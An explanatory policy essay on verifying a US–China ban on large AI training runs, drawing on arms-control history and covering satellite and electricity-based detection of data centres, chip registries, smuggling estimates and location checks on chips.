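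After Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government has explained how this would work. The agreement would be very hard to verify, because an outsider cannot see whether an officer considered a machine's recommendation or simply approved it.

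The published terms do not limit what either country may train or deploy, and they give neither side a right to observe or inspect. They set no deadline for replies and no procedure for handling an unsatisfactory answer. The channel could still be valuable in an emergency, for instance if an AI system attacked a foreign network without its owner's approval and the owner wanted to say so quickly. But although a state has reason to report an accident that a rival might mistake for an attack, it has no similar reason to admit to a secret training run.

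### What an AI clause would need

An accusation about a hidden data centre would probably begin with intelligence, such as an intercepted message or a source inside a company. Showing the evidence could expose the source and reveal to the suspect what to hide next time, but if the accuser withholds it, other governments have to take the accuser's word. During the test-ban negotiations, some states wanted to exclude such evidence from inspection requests. The final treaty allows it, but Chalmers and Wingo note that other parties may not understand or trust it.

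An accuser could use a secret tip to decide where to look and then present less sensitive evidence, such as a commercial satellite image of new cooling equipment. An agreement could also give each party a yearly quota of visits that require no explanation. A government could use one visit for the suspicious building and others for ordinary buildings, so the host would not know which visit had followed a tip. The quota would have to be small enough for honest operators to tolerate, so these visits would be a poor way to search a whole country.

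Evidence from a neutral body might persuade more governments to question a suspected violator. After the chemical weapons organisation confirmed that a nerve agent had poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, 45 states formally questioned Russia. In 2023, only seven did so over reports that Russian troops had used riot control agents in Ukraine. The organisation had reached no conclusion about those reports. Chalmers and Wingo think the independent finding may explain the difference, although the cases also differed in the seriousness of the chemical and the fame of the victim. In both cases, Russia replied with questions of its own and the doubts remained.

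An AI clause should also set limits on complaints, given how much paperwork Russia produced in 2022. It could require the accuser to name a site, a period and the rule at issue, and let the inspectorate reject complaints that omit any of these. The test-ban treaty allows penalties for frivolous inspection requests but not for frivolous requests for clarification.

Existing agreements differ greatly in how quickly a suspect must respond:

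| Agreement | Deadline | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| Seabed Treaty | None | The parties, then the Security Council |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Formal meeting within 60 days of a request | The parties, then the Security Council |
| Test-ban treaty | Reply within 48 hours, or 96 hours if the request goes through the council | The parties, through the council or a conference |
| US–China AI channel | None announced | Nobody named |

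Sixty days would be too slow for many AI violations. In that time, a cluster of 1,000 H100s could exceed the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP proposed by Scher and colleagues twice, and the operator could then copy the model elsewhere and delete the records. The test-ban deadlines are a better model, but they are untested because the treaty is not yet in force, and even 48 hours is long enough to wipe a disk. An AI clause would therefore need to require the suspect to leave its chips and records untouched from the moment a request arrives. It would also need to allow an inspection request to proceed while the talks continue.

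The hardest question is who should judge. Asia Society finds that neither the American nor the Chinese government has a body with both the expertise to evaluate advanced models and the authority to act on the results. The main American testing centre, CAISI, relies on voluntary agreements with companies and cannot stop a model's release, and China has no equivalent with clear powers. An international inspectorate would have to compete for staff. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put inspectors' pay at the nuclear and chemical agencies at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers working on frontier AI.

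The clause could have technical staff report what they measured, for example that a cluster had done ten times its declared work, and leave member governments to decide whether this broke the agreement. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, however, the United States or China could veto a decision against itself. The agreement could get around such a veto by specifying in advance which findings let the other parties suspend their own obligations without a vote.

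## Why states kept or broke bans that were hard to check

In more than fifty years under the seabed and space treaties, no government has publicly shown that another put a nuclear weapon in orbit or on the ocean floor. The treaties' complaint procedures explain little of this record, because nobody has formally used them. One explanation is that the weapons were hardly worth having. The other is that the treaties changed what governments planned and made deploying the weapons more politically damaging.

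### Weapons of little use

Defense Secretary Robert McNamara revealed the Soviet orbital tests at a news conference in November 1967 and explained why the weapon did not worry him. He said American planners had studied a similar system some years earlier and decided against it (McNamara 1967, transcript, *News Conference of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara*). A rocket can carry only a smaller warhead into orbit than it could throw as an ordinary missile, and the warhead lands much less accurately, so it could not reliably destroy a missile in a silo. The weapon suited only targets that could escape if warned, chiefly the bombers at about 40 American bases, and destroying those would take many warheads. McNamara thought the Soviet Union was clearly not going to keep that many in orbit, where they would also give the United States more warning and targets to shoot at.

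According to *The Province of All Mankind*, a history of American space diplomacy, a 1962 US intelligence estimate had similarly judged that orbital weapons would compare badly with land-based missiles until the end of the decade, and that Moscow might want one mainly for propaganda.

Submarines were a better place for missiles than the seabed because they can move, carry a crew to maintain the missiles, and come up to receive orders. A fixed launcher depends on secrecy, since an enemy who finds it once can destroy it at any later time. Control and upkeep probably mattered more than cost, since the US Navy chose submarines over the much cheaper Orca capsule.

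The wording of the treaties fits the explanation that states gave up what they could spare. The United States made sure the seabed ban did not cover its listening systems, and the superpowers made sure the space ban did not cover their spy satellites and long-range missiles.

### What the treaties may have added

Some people wanted orbital weapons. In the late 1950s the American generals Curtis LeMay and Donald Putt argued for starting research at once, and the economist Thomas Schelling thought bombs in orbit might make a surprise attack less tempting. Donald Quarles, the deputy defense secretary, forbade the Air Force to consider orbital weapons in its plans. *The Province of All Mankind* credits the restraint of those years partly to military calculation and partly to a political campaign to keep space peaceful. Putting bombs in orbit would therefore have been politically damaging even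 without a treaty, although a treaty could have increased the damage.

*The Province of All Mankind* summarises the historian Hal Brands's view that the Outer Space Treaty helped create the atmosphere for later agreements on nuclear weapons. If he is right, a government that broke the treaty would have risked more than its reputation in space. Another historian, Walter McDougall, called the treaty "all show and no substance" as a way of keeping space free of weapons.

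The Soviet orbital missile is the best available test of whether a ban that was hard to check restrained a state, but the evidence is weak. Moscow deployed the missile in 1968 and said that it complied with the Outer Space Treaty because it would never complete an orbit, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The FOBS of War*. McNamara also gave the breach of an agreement as one reason the Soviet Union was unlikely to keep the weapon in orbit. But Soviet engineers had begun designing such missiles in 1961, before the treaty existed, so the treaty may not explain why the missile was meant to fly less than a full orbit.

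The missile's retirement is just as hard to interpret. *Tests of Soviet Fractional Orbital Bombardment System (FOBS)* (Hughes, 1967), a State Department intelligence memo from August 1967, predicted that the United States would have warning satellites in service during 1970. The satellites would detect the launch and remove much of the surprise, and the archive that published the memo links them to the Soviet decision to retire the missiles. But a 1979 arms agreement had also banned fractional orbital missiles by name, and the Soviet Union withdrew its own about four years later.

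Both explanations predict that there would be no banned weapons in orbit or on the seabed. Internal government papers could help distinguish between them if they recorded that officers asked for one of these weapons and leaders refused because of the treaty. Soviet papers would be the most useful, but few are open.

The Seabed Treaty lets a coastal state put nuclear weapons on the seabed within 12 miles of its own shore, and France, a nuclear power, never joined the treaty. Yet nobody has confirmed a seabed missile in either case. This supports the view that the weapons were of little use, though shallow coastal water is a bad place to hide a missile and France may not have wanted to be the only state to deploy one.

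The Outer Space Treaty would be better tested if the weapon it bans became more valuable, and that may be happening now. A weapon that could disable thousands of satellites might appeal to a state that relies on satellites less than its rivals do. If Russia launched the Sputnik-S satellite, the treaty would have failed as soon as a state had a use for the weapon. If Russia didn't launch it, that would be much weaker evidence that the treaty works.

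### The Soviet biological programme

The Biological Weapons Convention banned weapons that one party, the Soviet Union, did want. The treaty took effect in March 1975 without any inspections. The Soviet Union, one of the three states that kept the treaty's official records, was already breaking it by then.

In 1973 and 1974 the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made medicines and vaccines. It and its military partners eventually employed perhaps 60,000 people. Ken Alibek, who ran Biopreparat's plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, later said the plant could have made 300 tonnes of anthrax in less than a year of wartime production. The weapons programme went on until at least 1992, 17 years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect.

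An operation of this size could stay hidden because little of it looked unusual. The tanks used to grow anthrax can also grow bacteria for vaccines, and the convention allows work on dangerous germs for protective purposes. Satellite photographs could show the buildings but not what was made inside them.

The clearest warning came from an accident whose cause took 13 years to settle. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the large city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States publicly questioned this in 1980, but some American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible, and outsiders could not examine the site. In 1992, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the outbreak. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson then traced where the victims had been and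 found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

Defectors revealed the rest. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed an institute in Leningrad, fled to Britain in October 1989 and described a programme far larger than Western governments had imagined. In January 1991 American and British experts visited four of the sites. Their hosts were evasive and kept them out of some areas, but the experts left convinced that the work was meant for weapons. Alibek, by then Biopreparat's second-in-command, defected to the United States in 1992 and confirmed that it was.

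*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) attributes the convention's failure to its lack of verification and its reliance on states' own reports. Inspectors would have made the programme harder to hide, but the Soviet Union had resisted foreign inspectors for decades and might not have signed a convention that required them.

The lack of inspections may also have encouraged the cheating. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, but Alibek said he and his colleagues assumed the American programme was continuing in secret. He changed his mind only after touring American sites in December 1991. The belief suited people whose jobs depended on making weapons, but no Soviet official could check it.

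### Full access in Antarctica

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 has the opposite design. It bans military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests on the continent, and gives observers from its main parties access to every station at any time. Observers may also fly over any area and inspect ships and aircraft at the points where they unload. Governments must give advance notice of their expeditions and stations. There have been dozens of inspections since they began in 1963, and none reported a military violation.

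The parties to the Antarctic Treaty had little reason to violate it. A military base in Antarctica is expensive to supply and far from any likely target. Argentina, Britain and Chile do claim overlapping territory there, and in 1952 Argentine sailors fired over the heads of a British landing party. But the treaty removed much of the motive for such clashes by providing that nothing a state does while the treaty is in force can strengthen a claim.

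States also risked little by opening their stations to inspectors. The stations hold scientists, fuel and instruments, and a visitor learns almost nothing there about the host's armed forces at home. Antarctica therefore shows that rivals can tolerate very free inspection when they have little to hide.

### How much a state can afford to reveal

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the second of those conditions, having few secrets at the inspected site, decides many negotiations. Inspections have to reveal enough to show that a state is complying. If they also reveal how to attack or outbuild that state, it will refuse them.

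Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. Leaving out a small discount for delay, monitoring deters cheating if:

[*p* + *d* × (1 − *p*)] × *S* ≥ *p* × *G* − *k*

*p* is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and *d* is the chance that monitors catch it if it has not yet succeeded. *S* is what the agreement saves the two sides, which is the most the watching state could offer as a reward for compliance. *G* is what the cheat gains by succeeding rather than being punished, and *k* is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward the cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

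Inspection has to be closer when a state can cheat faster. Suppose that *S* is 10, *G* is 50 and *k* is 1. If a secret effort has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period, monitors need to catch about a third of unfinished efforts to deter it. If the chance of success doubles to 20 per cent, they need to catch nearly 88 per cent.

If inspections become intrusive enough, the inspecting state would gain more by exploiting what it learned than by keeping the agreement. An agreement is therefore possible only if less intrusive inspections can deter cheating. If inspections reveal nothing of military value beyond whether a state is complying, an agreement is always possible in the model, however tempting it is to cheat.

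In Coe and Vaynman's case study of Iraq in the 1990s, the country had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that guarded him. Inspectors had good reason to visit that office, because it had also hidden the weapons programmes. But the United States was trying to have Saddam overthrown, and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams, so he had reason to fear that inspections would threaten his safety. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded. An AI agreement that treated every refusal of access as proof of a violation could repeat this mistake.

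Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit only large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. Limits on aircraft would have required visits to factories, because a plant that made airliners could switch to bombers. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have exposed how low its stocks of war material had fallen and so undermined its promise to defend France.

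Negotiators can sometimes limit what inspections reveal. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting any Soviet missile site at any time, then realised that it could not accept such visits itself. The 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles provided for narrower inspections, with a sensor at one Soviet factory that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. Soviet leaders had also come to suspect that their generals were resisting inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence. How much a state thinks it can safely show is therefore partly a political judgement. This makes the theory hard to test, because an observer can always say after a deal that the risk must have been small.

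Coe and Vaynman's theory explains little about the seabed and space treaties if the weapons they banned were worthless. Coe and Vaynman assume that a state would arm without an agreement, and they set aside the case where it would not, because nobody would then need a deal.

### When permitted and banned work look alike

In another theory of arms control, the difficulty of verification depends on how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses of a technology, and on how widely armed forces and businesses use it. If the uses look alike, a verifier needs closer access, but if the technology is widespread, that access exposes secrets unrelated to the agreement.

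| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since the 1970s: limits checked by satellite, later with inspections | Warships: limits checked by each side's own intelligence |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear material: close inspection of a small number of sites | Anti-satellite weapons and modern biotechnology: no agreement, or one without verification |

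Military and civilian space technology became harder to tell apart. In the 1960s there were few satellites, and American analysts thought they could work out what most of them were for. By the late 1970s armies and businesses both used satellites, and a spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also wreck one. The superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to restrict anti-satellite weapons, and failed each time. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that the Shuttle was harmless but struggled to find a way to prove it.

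Theories differ on why the superpowers could limit long-range missiles in 1972 after failing to agree on a freeze in 1964. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. The rival explanation is that the missiles had become easier to recognise, because the Soviet Union had moved them into silos while its space rockets still flew from open launch pads. Both changes happened at about the same time. For AI, the first explanation would support building better detectors, while the second would support rules that make lawful work look different from unlawful work.

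### What the theories imply for AI

Each of these factors works against an AI ban, because the gain from cheating could be very large and a single secret training run might deliver it. The model of secret arming also depends on the cheating state revealing its new strength in order to bargain with it. A government with a forbidden AI model might prefer to use it quietly, for research or for breaking into foreign networks, and the agreement would then continue unchanged.

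Permitted and banned AI work run on the same chips, so an inspector who looked closely enough to tell them apart might also see a company's training methods, its customers' data or a military project. Inspectors in Iraq faced a similar overlap, because Saddam's bodyguards and the country's weapons files were once in the same office. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a verification scheme for the Biological Weapons Convention because of a similar concern about proprietary information in biotechnology.

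States can make a ban easier to check by restricting more than the dangerous activity. Coe and Vaynman point out that the interwar powers could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, which would have made a secret tank force easy to spot but cost the economy far too much. The equivalent for AI would be to switch chips off. A member of the technical governance team at MIRI, the institute behind the draft by Scher and colleagues, describes this in a post as technically straightforward but costly. A neutral inspectorate, or equipment that reports only whether a rule was broken, would cost less if both governments trusted it.

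### Whether frightened governments would cheat

All this assumes that governments would want to cheat. MIRI's post argues that leaders who believed superintelligence would probably kill everyone would accept very intrusive checks, spend billions on improving them, and threaten to destroy the AI infrastructure of any country that refused the checks. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, also sees a common interest, since neither government gains from losing control of its own systems.

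This matters a great deal because, by the post's guess, chips equivalent to between 10,000 and 500,000 H100s would escape the verifiers. At 40 per cent utilisation, 500,000 H100s could exceed even the loosest proposed limit, 10²⁷ FLOP, in about two months.

A state can gain by breaking a ban even if it fears the shared danger that the ban is meant to prevent. Suppose that going beyond the agreed limit gives a state a lead worth 10 and sets its rival back by 10. It also adds a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe in which each side would lose 500, an expected loss of 5 each. Overall, the cheating state gains 5 and its rival loses 15. Their combined loss of 10 is a reason to ban the step, but a state would still gain by taking it in secret.

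If leaders became more afraid and rated the harm from a catastrophe at 2,000, the same step would have an expected loss of 20, and they would no longer gain by cheating. But leaders that frightened would presumably agree on a stricter limit. A step past that limit might add only a 0.2 per cent chance of catastrophe, which is an expected loss of 4. If the lead were still worth 10, they would again gain by cheating.

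This argument is weakest where it assumes that a small breach of a strict limit would still produce a valuable lead. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, existing models trained above the limit stay in use. A secret run slightly above the limit would probably produce a model worse than those already allowed, so a state would have to go well past the limit to gain from cheating, into the range that its own leaders feared. Better algorithms would gradually weaken this protection.

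The Soviet biological weapons programme suggests that fear of an accident can't be relied on to make a state keep a ban. The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk showed Soviet leaders that their weapons could kill their own citizens, but the work continued for more than a decade. That leak was a local disaster, though, and a government might be more careful with something it thought could kill everyone. It might also start a secret project because it had convinced itself that its own scientists would be more careful than the other side's.

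Iraq's experience suggests that frightened leaders will not necessarily let inspectors in. Saddam Hussein had no banned weapons left and faced the threat of invasion, yet he kept inspectors away from places where he felt their access would put him at personal risk. A Chinese or American leader might likewise want an AI ban to succeed but refuse to let a rival's inspectors into a data centre that also served the intelligence services.

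Wagman would make cheating easier to detect and worse for the cheater, so that each government could be confident enough of the other's restraint. Shared fear could reduce the checking needed for that confidence, but fear is hard to verify, and a government that stopped being afraid would have strong reason to hide it.

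## Finding undeclared chips and data centres

A government that wanted to train a forbidden model in secret would need chips the verifier did not know about and a place to run them. The verifier can search for either. Data centres show up in satellite images and electricity records if they are large enough. The most advanced chips come from a few factories, so inspectors could in principle count them as they leave and follow them to their destinations. Analysts can use the number of missing chips to estimate how large a site to look for, and inspectors can search suspicious buildings for the missing chips.

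### What satellites can see

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat usually stands outdoors. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research group finds and measures AI data centres, lists three features that together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse or a factory. Cooling units, which look like rectangular boxes with fans on top, sit next to the building or on its roof. Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in rows along the walls. The site also needs a substation to receive power from the grid. In the United States the substation is usually an open grey slab covered with equipment. In China it is often inside a building, but the cables are still visible.

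Counting the cooling units gives an estimate of a site's size:

power used by the computers = number of cooling units × capacity of each ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. At a Google data centre in Omaha, analysts saw seven cooling towers with two large fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), which almost exactly matched a permit document. Epoch AI expects its estimates of the electrical power available to the computers to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 per cent of the time. Misidentifying the equipment can produce much larger errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the analysts mistook another kind of cooler for cooling towers and estimated 1,500 MW, far too much for a building of that size.

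A data centre is easier to spot while it is under construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of a site in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, with the developer's announcements. Fenced construction yards were visible in May 2024, five months before the company announced the project. In April 2025 the company said the steel structures were complete, but an image from less than three weeks earlier showed unfinished foundations. Before the roof goes on, an image may show where the rows of computers will stand. Because satellite companies keep their old images, a verifier who later suspects a building can check images taken before it had a roof.

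The Federation of American Scientists is less hopeful about finding a data centre without a tip. Even a very large one may look too ordinary to identify that way, and a smaller one may occupy part of an existing office or industrial building. Epoch AI usually starts with a tip. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's analysts searched images of the county and recognised buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. In a secretive country, the tip might have to come from a spy or a whistleblower.

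Software could speed up the search, but the tests so far are easier than the real task. *Infra-Bench CLS* (Guthrie, Oughton and colleagues, 2026) tested seven image-recognition models on free satellite images with ten-metre pixels. Data centres scored 77.6 per cent on a measure that combines how many of them a model recognises with how often its identifications are right. Only airports and railway stations scored higher. But every image was centred on a known piece of infrastructure, and the model only had to choose among 13 types, such as airports, solar farms and storage tanks. The types did not include warehouses or factories, the buildings most like data centres.

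### Where the 10-megawatt figure comes from

Koopmanschap and Barten examined how these signs fade as a site gets smaller. They count roughly one kilowatt for each H100-equivalent.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible outside | Buildings with similar cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | Mostly much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units on the roof or a concrete pad | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
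| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43 per cent of American commercial buildings |

A building of about 2,000 square metres can hold 10,000 H100-equivalents. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above roughly 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones. There are millions of smaller buildings, so many have a tower, but a row of large towers next to a 2,000-square-metre building would be unusual. The cooling plant for 1,000 H100-equivalents does not stand out, and 100 H100-equivalents fit in a shipping container.

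The only test behind the 10 MW figure is a classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025, a program that tries to tell data centres from other buildings. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample. It missed all four of the smaller ones, which used 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis, and they do not report how many large sites it included. That number matters, because a perfect score on a small sample is compatible with a fair number of misses. If a program finds every site in a test, then with 95 per cent confidence:

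highest plausible miss rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of sites tested

A program that found all 20 sites in a test could still miss about one in seven sites in wider use, and lowering that limit to one in a hundred would take a perfect score on 300 sites. The four misses are also weak evidence about sites between 3.2 and 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten give no false-alarm rate. A program that wrongly flagged one ordinary building in a thousand would produce 1,000 false leads for every million buildings it examined.

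They conclude that sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody is deliberately hiding them. They think deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out, although one of 100,000 would be hard to conceal. They call this part of their analysis very uncertain and note that intelligence agencies may have better methods than public researchers.

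Some large data centres are hard to recognise even though nobody has tried to hide them. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power in the same space.

Newer chips also do more work per watt. The computers at Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, use 946 MW for 1.11 million H100-equivalents, or about 0.85 kW each, according to Epoch AI's figures. If chips keep becoming more efficient, a site just under 10 MW will hold more computing power with each generation.

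### Steady demand for electricity

A data centre draws power day and night, while most offices and shops use much less after closing time. Electricity companies can see the difference in their records. But smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and large hospitals also run around the clock, and American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, some as large as the biggest AI sites were until recently. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, few enough to check one by one. The estimate rose to between 10,000 and 30,000 for data centres above 0.1 MW, and millions of ordinary businesses use a similar amount of power.

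Some well-known AI models took little power to train. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives the example of BLOOM, a large language model from 2022, whose training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. An electricity company would have had no reason to notice that. The paper also notes that no published study measures how often power records would lead investigators to mistake other activities for AI training.

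Images and power records are more useful together. Suppose images wrongly flag one ordinary building in a thousand and power records one in a hundred. If the errors were unrelated, only ten ordinary buildings in a million would be flagged by both. In practice the errors would overlap, because a chemical plant may have both cooling towers and steady power demand. Getting power records also requires the suspected state's cooperation, since they belong to its electricity companies, whereas satellite images can be taken without anyone's permission.

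Other sensors can help once a site is under suspicion. Heat-sensing satellites can detect a warm roof or cooling plant, and one launched in March 2026 can distinguish features 3.5 metres across. Instruments on the ground can detect vibration from cooling machinery, even at an underground site. They must be close to the site, so Koopmanschap and Barten regard them as a way to confirm a suspicion.

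### How much the public surveys cover

In late November 2026, Epoch AI's survey covered 96 AI data centres, whose computers could draw a combined 15,100 MW. The largest used more than 1,000 MW and the smallest less than 50 MW. Earlier in the year, Koopmanschap and Barten reported that Epoch AI had located about 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. By 3 December, Epoch AI estimated that it covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent chance that the true figure was between 30 and 79 per cent.

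The missing half is probably not being concealed. Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites, on the United States and on data centres that opened in 2024 or later, and it acknowledges that many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing power. A treaty inspectorate would begin with owners' declarations, which should account for most of the missing half, and would search only for what was left. But the survey shows how much patient work a search takes even in an open society, where companies publicise their projects and local governments post building permits online. Data centres there also usually need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application often gives the address, the owner and the number of buildings.

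### Following chips from the factory

Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to a United Nations brief on verification (2025). Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the fast memory that AI chips need, and TSMC also dominates the process that joins the memory to the processor.

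Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system based on these few plants. Inspectors would register each chip at the factory and track it through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. Governments would normally refuse transfers to anywhere else, and any plant that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop production. In the worst case, the parties could halt all production of new AI chips.

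The main advantage of this approach is that it works whatever the size of the building, because a registered chip is missing whether it has gone to a cluster of 100,000 chips or 100. Small thefts would matter more if better algorithms let a cheat manage with fewer chips, but inspectors would still have a serial number to look for. A secret chip factory is not currently a practical way around the system, because making frontier chips is too complex and needs too large a plant.

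*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the period in which only a few companies make advanced chips is ending, while some of the hardware a treaty would need is years from being ready. China already makes its own AI chips, so an agreement would need inspectors in Chinese plants as well as in Taiwan.

Chips also become harder to track once they leave the factory. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how Nvidia's chips reach customers through server makers, a few large distributors and many small resellers around the world. Avellar and Grunewald propose that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American agency that enforces export controls, set up a central registry of chips and their owners. BIS's existing records show what exporters have shipped over the years, but not what is in a particular building today.

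### What smuggling has shown

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have been evading the rules. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. Evidence from indictments and investigative reporting alone points to nearly 300,000.

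Figures for this trade are rough. In an earlier attempt to measure it, the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Sellers' stated stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

The smuggled chips presumably went to many buyers, most of whom wanted them for ordinary business, so 660,000 should not be treated as the likely size of a secret project. But the trade shows that hundreds of thousands of chips can get past controls that depend largely on sellers checking their customers. Outsiders learned of it late, and they still know the total only to within a factor of five or six. An AI agreement would also have to give the present owners a reason to declare these chips. Owners who expected punishment or confiscation might not declare them,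 even if they had no intention of breaking the ban.

### Checking where a chip is

A registry is only useful if someone can check that the chips are where it says. One method uses the time a signal takes to reach a chip and return. A trusted server at a known location sends a message, and the chip answers with a digital signature that only it should be able to produce. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so:

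greatest possible distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a server queries a chip over fibre and gets an answer in two milliseconds, the chip is no more than 200 kilometres away. A slow answer proves much less, because the network may have caused the delay. Developers have tested a basic version of this check on H100s, and Nvidia is working on its own. Avellar and Grunewald cite an estimate of less than $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers.

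They rate this method as highly effective but warn that a capable adversary could interfere with the network or the servers. It also works only once a chip has been installed and connected, and nobody running a secret cluster would want its chips to respond. The method would help a treaty mainly when a registered chip stopped responding, because inspectors would know which chip to ask about and who was responsible for it.

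Inspectors could also pick serial numbers at random and ask the owner to send those chips in within a day or two. This would not be much of a burden, because data centres replace faulty chips anyway. One study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre found a replacement rate of about 0.45 per cent a year. If an owner has secretly moved a share *q* of its chips, the chance that *n* requests will include at least one of them is:

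1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

Random requests are much more likely to catch large diversions than small ones. Thirty requests would have a 96 per cent chance of exposing an owner that had moved a tenth of its chips, but only a 26 per cent chance if it had moved a hundredth.

Avellar and Grunewald compare ten methods that they think the United States could introduce within about a year:

| Method | Use so far | Effectiveness |
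|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Already in use | High |
| Random return requests | New | High |
| Location check by signal delay | New | High |
| Video inspection with fixed cameras | Similar methods in use | Medium |
| Video tour directed by an auditor | Similar methods in use | Medium |
| Stricter checks on buyers' identity | Already in use | Medium |
| Audits of those identity checks | Similar methods in use | Medium |
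| Audits of computing sold by cloud companies | New | Medium |
| Checks on shipping documents | Similar methods in use | Low |
| Comparing a buyer's stated use with its business | Similar methods in use | Low |

The ratings are the researchers' judgement and do not come from tests. Inspection is the only method they consider both established and highly effective, but even inspectors can be deceived. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, inspectors were meant to see replica servers instead of the real ones. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend that inspectors read the labels and also check that the equipment works.

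All ten methods were designed for American export controls, under which the government can refuse to let a company buy more chips. They would need some changes to work in a treaty between the United States and China. For example, Avellar and Grunewald suggest that owners send recalled chips to an American embassy, but China would probably insist on a neutral inspectorate and on the same access to chips in the United States.

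### Chips made before the agreement

If inspectors registered every new chip, the only ones left to hide would be those already in circulation when the agreement began. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives the parties 120 days to gather these into declared facilities. To find out whether they had all arrived, inspectors would have to do a subtraction:

unaccounted for = chips made − chips declared − chips scrapped

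Small errors in the totals can produce a large error in the estimate of undeclared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten use a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which 15.7 million can be traced to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are attributed to China and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of these, leaving roughly a million untraced, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

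These totals, given in H100-equivalents, are estimates that can be off by a similar amount. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in April 2026 the group found it had not subtracted some of Oracle's chips from the "other" category, which had inflated the world total by around 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent. Inspectors with access to the manufacturers' sales records should do better than researchers working from public sources. But if they were wrong by even 1 per cent, they could overlook 200,000 H100-equivalents, twice the size of the cluster that Koopmanschap and Barten think would be difficult to conceal.

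A million H100-equivalents would fit in a single data centre the size of Colossus 2, which satellites would probably find, but they could also be spread across 100 sites at the 10 MW limit or 10,000 shipping containers. Analysts who know how many chips are missing therefore still do not know what kind of building to look for, although they can stop searching once they have found that many.

Hidden chips would not wear out quickly. At the replacement rate in the supercomputing study, a hidden stock would lose only about 2 per cent of its chips in five years, though older chips may fail more often. Meanwhile, better algorithms would let the remaining chips train more capable models.

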